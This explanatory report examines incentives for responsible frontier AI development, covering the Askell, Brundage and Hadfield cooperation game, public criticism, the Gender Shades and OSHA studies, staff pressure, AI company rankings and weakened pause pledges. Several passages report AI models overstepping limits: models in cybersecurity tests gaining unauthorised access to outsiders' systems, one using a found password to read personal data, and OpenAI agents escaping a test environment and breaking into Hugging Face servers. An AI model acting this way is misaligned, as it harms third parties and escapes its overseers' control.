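# Incentives for responsible AI development: reputation, markets, law and access to compute

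## Why AI developers may underinvest in safety, and four ways to change that

Incentives for responsible AI development are rewards and penalties that give companies a reason to build AI carefully. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists four kinds: public praise and criticism, money from customers and funders, legal penalties, and privileged access to something AI developers particularly need, such as the newest computer chips. The three researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, thought competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than the public and many of the companies themselves would want. The problem matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

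### What care is, and what it costs

Askell and colleagues consider an AI system responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks of harm, given how severe the harm could be, and accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. By this definition, a company that releases an untested model has not been responsible, even if the model happens to hurt nobody. If the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, the risk has to be very low.

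A responsible developer tests its systems while building them, studies their likely social effects before release, and is willing to delay a release or abandon a project. It looks for risks of accidents and misuse, and of slower damage to society, such as mass unemployment or a greater chance of war.

All this takes time, as well as money for data, testing and research. It can also mean giving up features or sales. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful, and a company that refuses on civil liberties grounds to build a facial recognition system loses the sale. Frontier developers now make such sacrifices on a large scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*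 (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety projects. Separately, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

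The greatest drawback of safety work for a company may be losing its lead. The first company to market can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who are then reluctant to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. Economists call this a first-mover advantage, and the larger it is, the more a company loses with each month of testing. Askell and colleagues concede that it is uncertain whether this advantage exists in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the gains from being first. Askell and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. The analysis does not require the competition to have an end point, because companies that must keep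 improving to stay ahead of close rivals also have reason to hurry.

### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. In most industries, companies have much of their incentive to make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages to the injured, and regulators impose fines. AI companies face the same pressures, but there are several reasons to expect them to be weaker.

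Buyers cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is. They cannot evaluate aviation software either, but AI is harder to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) produces a particular output. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one have no reason to pay more for the safe one. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor plan if a failure could be catastrophic.

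Regulators also lack good information, so they may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. More disclosure would help only up to a point, because developers do not fully understand their own systems. An overconfident company will underinvest in safety without meaning to. A company that dislikes one country's rules can also often move to another.

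Developers may also underinvest in safety because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. There are clearer examples in AI. When a court system buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer if the software is biased. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then read an individual's personal information.

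A company that does not bear such costs will spend too little on preventing them. It will also spend too little on producing benefits it cannot charge for. In Tsoy's model (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026), a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms may underinvest in safety because those firms do not pay it the full value of its safety work.

Liability law could in principle make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. But victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the firm that built an application on the model, the firm that deployed it and the user. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to attribute to anyone. Others are larger than the developer could pay for. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so it has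 little financial reason to care whether a disaster it causes costs other people $10 billion or $1 trillion.

### The race to the bottom

Competition can reduce safety even where these incentives exist. Suppose one company cuts its safety testing to move faster. This raises its chance of finishing first and lowers its rivals' chances, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. In the extreme case of such a race to the bottom, even the winner barely benefits from winning.

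A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem. Developers would all gain if they all showed restraint, but each expects to do better by not doing so. Some collective action problems benefit outsiders, as when a price war lowers prices for customers, but this race exposes outsiders to part of the risk.

Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but the pharmaceutical industry has not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability, industry self-regulation and customers have together made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In their view, these pressures have raised the minimum level of safety, although competition still drives firms towards it.

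People inside frontier companies report competitive pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 of their employees, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". These statements are good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence of how much safety work it has displaced. Companies also have an interest in blaming their rivals.

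### A game with two companies

Askell and colleagues model the problem as a game in which two companies each choose to be careful or careless, and each company's payoff depends on both choices. The table shows one company's payoffs. The letters come from the paper, and the numbers are an invented example.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | a = 3 | b = 0 |
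| **Company is careless** | c = 4 | d = 1 |

So *a* is the value of shared care, *b* is what a careful company gets when its rival cuts corners, *c* is what a company gets by cutting corners against a careful rival, and *d* is what each gets when both cut corners. Let *p* be the company's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the rival will be careful. The company does better by being careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

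The left side is the expected payoff of being careful, and the right side is the expected payoff of being careless. Anything that could change the decision must affect one of these five quantities, which is why the paper has five factors.

- **High trust** is a higher *p*. Companies can earn it by being open about what they spend on safety, or by committing publicly to a standard.
- **Shared upside** is a higher *a*. Early agreement on safety standards, for instance, may spare the whole industry some failures.
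- **Low exposure** is a higher *b*, meaning that a careful company loses less when others are careless. OpenAI gives the example of the EU rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that stuck with lead could not sell in the EU, so its refusal did little harm to those that had switched.
- **Low advantage** is a lower *c*. A company that makes a non-standard USB connector gains nothing by it, because the connector will not fit most devices.
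- **Shared downside** is a lower *d*. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the whole American nuclear industry, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.

If a company believes its rival will be careful with probability p, the numbers in the table make care worth 3p and carelessness worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Carelessness is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever p is. If the company is 90% sure that its rival will be careful, care is worth 2.7 and carelessness 3.7. If it is only 10% sure, care is worth 0.3 and carelessness 1.3. More trust alone therefore doesn't make care the better choice. Both companies reason in the same way, so both are careless and each ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had been careful.

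A penalty above 1 for carelessness, whatever the rival does, would reverse the choice, as would a reward above 1 for care. The deterrent effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. For example, a penalty of 4 from public criticism would be more than enough to deter a company from carelessness if it were certain. But if only one careless release in five draws criticism, because most go unnoticed, the expected penalty is 0.8 and carelessness is still the better choice. To reverse that choice, the chance of criticism would have to exceed one in four, or the penalty would have to exceed 5.

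Some penalties depend on what the rival does. Customers who dislike a careless company, for example, can leave it only if someone offers a safer product. Suppose they impose a penalty of 2, but only when the rival is careful. That lowers *c* from 4 to 2 and leaves *d* at 1. Carelessness is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, against 3p for care, so the company will be careful only if *p* exceeds 1/2. The outcome now depends on trust, because both companies will be careful if each expects the other to be, and careless if each expects the other to be careless.

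A reward aimed only at the lone careful company has the opposite complication. If *b* rises from 0 to 2, say through a subsidy that makes up for being undercut, care pays only if *p* is below 1/2. A company that trusts its rival to be careful would still rather exploit it. Askell and colleagues note that in games with this structure, more trust leads to less care. A penalty or reward that applies regardless of the rival's conduct has the considerable advantage of avoiding both complications.

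There is some experimental evidence that trust and position in the race affect people's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They based their choices on what the opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Company boards may behave differently from participants in a simplified game, so the result is better evidence that these effects exist than of how strong they are.

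### How far the game fits real companies

The game assumes that companies care only about profit. The paper rejects this as a description of real companies and calls it a kind of worst case, because other motives will usually make companies more careful. It also warns that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause development under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the terms of the game, Kaplan was saying that *b* is too low. In October the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that, apart from embedded outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files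 Its S-1*). But a month later Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). So profit is not the only motive. But a delay of six weeks is a fairly modest sacrifice, and is not enough to conclude that good intentions can replace incentives.

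Care comes in degrees, since a company can test for a week or for a year, but the game allows only two options. An incentive may therefore lead a company to take somewhat more care, but still not enough. The game also assumes that companies choose deliberately and can see what their rivals are doing. In reality, a company may neglect safety without foreseeing the consequences, and rivals may disagree about whether it has kept an agreement.

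Companies that compete repeatedly can reward each other's care and retaliate against carelessness, so a model with only one round probably overstates the difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can alter the result. An abrupt leap in capabilities would make the problem harder. If one company could gain a decisive lead from a single system, customers and courts might have no later chance to punish it, and checks before release would matter far more.

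### The four incentives and what they change

Askell and colleagues propose extra incentives because existing ones may be too weak and some could be deliberately strengthened. They work out which of a developer's payoffs are changed by customers, by regulation and by liability. The same reasoning applies to praise and to access to compute, the specialised chips and processing time that developers need to train and run AI models.

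| Incentive | What it consists of | Payoffs it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Social | A gain or loss in standing from public praise or criticism | Praise raises *a* and *b*; criticism lowers *c* and *d* |
| Economic | A gain or loss of money from customers, funders or public buyers | Extra revenue for safe systems raises *a* and *b*; lost revenue for unsafe ones lowers *c* and *d* |
| Legal | Fines, damages, bans or criminal penalties | Penalties lower *c* and *d*; a ban that works removes the careless option |
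| Domain-specific | A reward in something AI developers particularly need, above all early or extra compute | Access for careful companies raises *a* and *b*; withholding it from careless ones lowers *c* and *d* |

If an incentive makes a developer more likely to take care, and rivals can see this, it also raises *p*. This is why the three authors expect well-designed incentives to help with all five factors at once.

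The incentives differ in strength in ways the table does not show. Legal penalties can apply whatever the rival does, so they do not depend on trust, but they need a regulator or court that can recognise carelessness. Economic penalties fall mainly on *c* because, as in the example, customers need somewhere else to go. Compute is unusual because it can directly offset the time a company loses by being careful. A developer that falls behind by spending three months on testing could recover some of that time through early access to faster chips.

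Social incentives require neither legislation nor a purchasing budget. They can also work indirectly, by changing what a company believes about its risks and opportunities. Amodei describes one way this happens, through hiring. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures, but his account suggests how a good reputation could bring a developer something it needs, such as recruits, and so increase the benefit of being careful first. Criticism is harder to make effective, because someone has to notice the careless conduct and the company has to lose something as a result.

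## How public criticism changes what a company does

Public criticism can make a company more careful, but only if several things happen. Someone has to measure what the company does, publish the result and name the company. An audience has to care enough to react, and its reaction has to hurt the company. The company then has to fix the problem rather than hide it or attack the critic.

A company tempted to cut corners will consider how likely public criticism is to hurt it. In the earlier game with two companies, a penalty of 4 from criticism deterred carelessness only if the chance of incurring it was above one in four. Suppose that measurement, publication, reaction and cost each have a 70% chance of happening once the step before has happened. The chance that the company incurs the penalty is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so carelessness is still just worth it even though each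 step is fairly likely.

### Where the process breaks down

Outsiders often cannot see the conduct that deserves criticism, and while it stays hidden it cannot damage a company's reputation. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cited The New York Times. Some months after the warnings, in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

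People who know something may be afraid to publish it, or may not be allowed to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Small outside critics can also be vulnerable, because a legal dispute with a large company is a far heavier burden for them than for the company, whoever is right. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the non-profit publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI defended the subpoena at issue as a normal part of its litigation with Elon Musk.

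Even published criticism may be dismissed, especially if the harm it warns about has not happened yet. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found the argument about AI safety a little tedious because the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The Hugging Face break-in has since given critics a concrete event to point to, but evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

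### A test on facial analysis software

The clearest test of public criticism in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies a version of the paper without company names in December 2017, and published it with the names the following February.

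In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the same products in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in the audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
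|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their facial analysis products within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The audit had not named Amazon or Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

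The Gender Shades audit probably caused at least some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and their products improved most for the group on which the audit had found the worst results. Because the audit named several competitors at once, each also risked being the last to fix its product. IBM already had new results when Buolamwini presented the study in February 2018, so the prospect of publicity seems to have been enough to make it act.

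The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less convincing. There were only five companies, and nobody decided at random which ones to name. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the original audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too. More seriously, nobody had tested either product in 2017, so both might have improved greatly since then or not at all. Their overall error rates in 2018 were close to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that the improvement was not industry-wide, but the comparison is far from a controlled experiment.

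The defect was also unusually easy to criticise and to repair. Anyone with ordinary customer access and a suitable set of labelled photographs could measure it. The companies said their progress came largely from more varied training data, and the new versions were more accurate overall, so customers got a better product. A frontier developer that delays a release by three months for testing gets no such benefit. Outsiders also find it much harder to judge whether its tests were good enough.

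Fixing this problem did not fix related ones. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined 189 face recognition algorithms. When algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Gender Shades is good evidence that naming companies can speed up a cheap and specific repair, but much weaker evidence that criticism can make a company accept a large loss.

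### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming*, a study from outside AI by the economist Matthew Johnson (2020), has a much better design. It examined the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. From 2009, OSHA's policy was to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications if a fine reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies had little chance to stay just below it. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson could therefore separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

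Johnson measured the effect on other firms using OSHA's inspections, over the next three years, of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined facility. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection if the original fine was just above the cutoff than if it was just below. However, OSHA's offices did not strictly follow the rule for issuing press releases, and a fine above the cutoff made one only 24 percentage points more likely. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the usual 2.3. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations. The effect was smaller over longer distances but still about 0.7 violations for all workplaces within 50 kilometres. Serious injuries also fell.

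Johnson estimates that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), left out workplaces more than 5 kilometres away and put the figure at 40 or more. The number depends a good deal on what is counted, but either figure implies a large effect for one press release.

There is less evidence that the publicised facilities themselves improved. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Johnson excluded inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident. Most of the benefit seems to have come from firms that wanted to avoid similar publicity.

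After an OSHA press release, violations of the kinds it mentioned fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other kinds fell by the same amount. If managers had been reacting to the reminder that OSHA fines people, and not to the threat of bad publicity, they would probably have concentrated on the kinds in the press release. Johnson therefore sees no sign here that managers were learning OSHA's priorities. But the kinds in the press release were rarer to begin with, so their fall was larger in proportion (25% against 15%), and learning may have played some part.

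Johnson's most useful finding for AI is that a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres in areas where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the bad publicity to bargain for better conditions.

An effect of 73% is unlikely in AI. OSHA's inspectors have a legal right to enter workplaces, and they apply written standards to many similar firms. There are only a few frontier developers, and nobody has comparable powers to inspect them all. Published rankings of AI companies are meant to fill part of this gap, but they rely heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

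### What each audience can withhold

If criticism works through people who can penalise a company, its effect depends heavily on who hears it. Customers can stop buying, and one large buyer can do this quickly. Starbucks stopped doing business with a manufacturer of flavourings one week after OSHA publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Individual chatbot users can cancel their subscriptions, as some ChatGPT users did in a 2026 boycott, but each accounts for very little revenue.

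Investors can sell their shares, refuse new funding or vote against the managers. Some Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter that asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. But investors profit if a company reaches the market first, so many will object to carelessness only when they expect it to cost more than it earns.

Legislators have little they can withhold from a company immediately, but the prospect of a new law can be enough to change its conduct. Sorabh Tomar studied facilities that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions and found that they cut emissions partly out of concern about future legislation. A critical letter from a legislator does not oblige a company to do anything. In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic that its response to questions about its models' security incidents was "insufficient"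 and complained that it had not released the logs he had asked for. His office published the letter along with a similar one to OpenAI.

Public criticism has more effect when several of these audiences press a company at once. In June 2020, after mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to the police until there was a federal law regulating the technology. Several American cities and states had already restricted it. The companies gave up sales, which is more than they did after the Gender Shades audit, but with so many people pressing them, it is impossible to tell how much the audit contributed.

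### Staff

Employees can respond to criticism of their company by withholding their work. This threat is unusually strong in AI because few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies compete to hire them. When such a researcher leaves, the company loses time, and a competitor may gain time by hiring them. Staff also see test results and internal arguments that outsiders do not, so they can supply evidence for the criticism.

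In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Because Google gave up revenue to keep its staff, the case is better evidence of the power of criticism than one in which a company only updates its software. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

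Staff pressure also helped change company policy at OpenAI in 2024. The company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing their shares. The agreements also prohibited any mention of their existence, so hardly anyone outside the company could object to them. After the press revealed the terms and employees protested, OpenAI said it would release former staff from them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that the company deserved credit for the change but that staff might still fear other retaliation, "such as being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). Hilton had just signed an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing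 concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In July, five senators questioned OpenAI about its employee agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News.

OpenAI's reversal required little sacrifice. It let former employees talk, but the company did not have to delay a product or spend more on safety. It also left open how much current employees could share with outsiders, which became the subject of a bitter dispute two years later.

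Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying a thorough investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. The company also had other reasons to worry about security, as police had earlier arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive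 meeting room.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the stated reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to human monitoring, and the three wrote that he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

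OpenAI has given too few details for an outsider to decide between these accounts, and both may be partly right. Frontier developers have secrets worth protecting, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good motive. But if the remaining staff conclude that talking to an outside evaluator could get them fired, they will do it less, even if OpenAI never intended that effect. The three researchers fear it has already happened, though nobody has measured it. Constantin reported that the twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to say whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

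An employee can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer person who might object from inside. A threat from many employees is much stronger than a single resignation, as Project Maven showed, but it depends on their skills being scarce. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies will have less to fear from a walkout.

### What praise adds

Companies have a reason to hide evidence that would draw criticism and to publish evidence that would earn praise. A company known for being careful also has more to lose from a careless release. Critics who want concessions have to acknowledge the ones they get, as Hilton did with OpenAI, because a company gains nothing by making them if its critics are equally harsh whatever it does.

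Companies may respond to public criticism by choosing evidence that makes them look good. After Gender Shades was published, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only cases where its software was more than 99% confident of the answer. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97%.

Praise may also be worth less when every company earns it. If a company can improve its reputation only by being more careful than its rival, praise works like the subsidy for the lone careful company in the earlier game, and being careful is worthwhile only if the company doubts that its rival will be careful. Praise for meeting a fixed standard avoids this problem because any number of companies can meet it.

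Apart from Amodei's anecdote about recruits, there seems to be little evidence, and no good measurement, of how public praise affects AI developers. The nearest evidence from other industries concerns comparison with peers. Tomar found that facilities cut emissions partly because disclosure let them see how they compared with their peers, which requires neither praise nor blame. *The Effect of Peer Comparisons on the Behavior of Facilities* (2025), a randomised trial of such comparisons among facilities under the US Clean Water Act, is due to end on 31 December 2026. It should give a better idea of whether comparison changes conduct, though a facility can learn that it is ahead of its peers without receiving public credit.

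## What rankings and public pledges have achieved

Rankings save critics work because someone has already put the same questions to many companies and published the results by name. Public pledges also help critics, because a company that breaks its own promise cannot easily complain that the standard was unfair. AI companies have responded to both by publishing more about what they do. It is much harder to find a case in which a ranking or a pledge made a frontier developer give up something valuable.

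### Points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks companies by how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Researchers at Stanford and three other American universities produce it. A company earns one point for each of 100 questions that it answers in enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about what went into each model, such as training data and compute. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its risks, and 36 are about how people use it and how the company deals with misuse.

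For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to fill in a report. They compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, mostly from public documents. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent the companies their provisional scores, and the discussions that followed raised the average by almost 10 points.

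| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mistral (France) | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that the index has changed what companies do. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information. The next year they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Every company scored in both years published something new. Several revealed how much computation they had used to train their main models. Others clarified simpler points, such as whether they employed people to create training data.

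The drop from 58 to 41 in 2025 is a poor measure of how much openness declined, because the researchers rewrote most of the questions. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were altered and 55 were new. The researchers also made some questions stricter on purpose. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. The group of companies changed too.

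Some of the decline is real, however. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it had used and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score fell partly because the company changed strategy and no longer made its main model available for anyone to download, as it had in 2024. The new, harder questions did not make a lower score inevitable, since IBM and the smaller developer Writer improved theirs.

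Five of the most important companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46, near the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to excel. If so, the index works mainly through fear of criticism. All five belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the researchers know of no evidence that it coordinates their answers. Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic declined to answer 27 of the questions, saying the information was proprietary. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may want such information before they buy.

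### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hopes to counter commercial pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The index's first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. Two more editions followed in July and December 2025, and the fourth, in July 2026, covered nine companies.

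For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. They used fixed descriptions of what each grade means, but decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

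| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Future of Life Institute gives the company a C in one place and a C+ in another. The two editions are also not strictly comparable, because the institute had added an expert to the panel and indicators on serious incidents and military use. The larger changes are easier to explain. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the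 first time, did not return the questionnaire.

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is probably the area where improvement would cost a frontier developer the most, and where publishing more documents would do the least to raise its grade.

The index has led companies to disclose some information. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used the questionnaire to share details of their whistleblowing policies. Johnson's study tested the effect of press releases on workplace safety, but nobody has similarly tested whether a grade changes how a company builds AI. All the large developers receive grades, so there is no obvious comparison group.

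### The retreat from promises to pause

Several frontier developers once promised in their safety frameworks to stop if their models became too dangerous. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul agreed to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

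Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened their individual pledges. The Future of Life Institute quotes successive versions of their policies, which the table summarises.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities (2023) | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
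| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower | Halt work on a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put further development or deployment on hold | At first, a response that "may involve" a hold; since then, no such pledge |
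| Meta | Stop development at critical risk and withhold release at high risk | Develop or deploy "with mitigations" (2026) |

Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind and Meta simply promised less.

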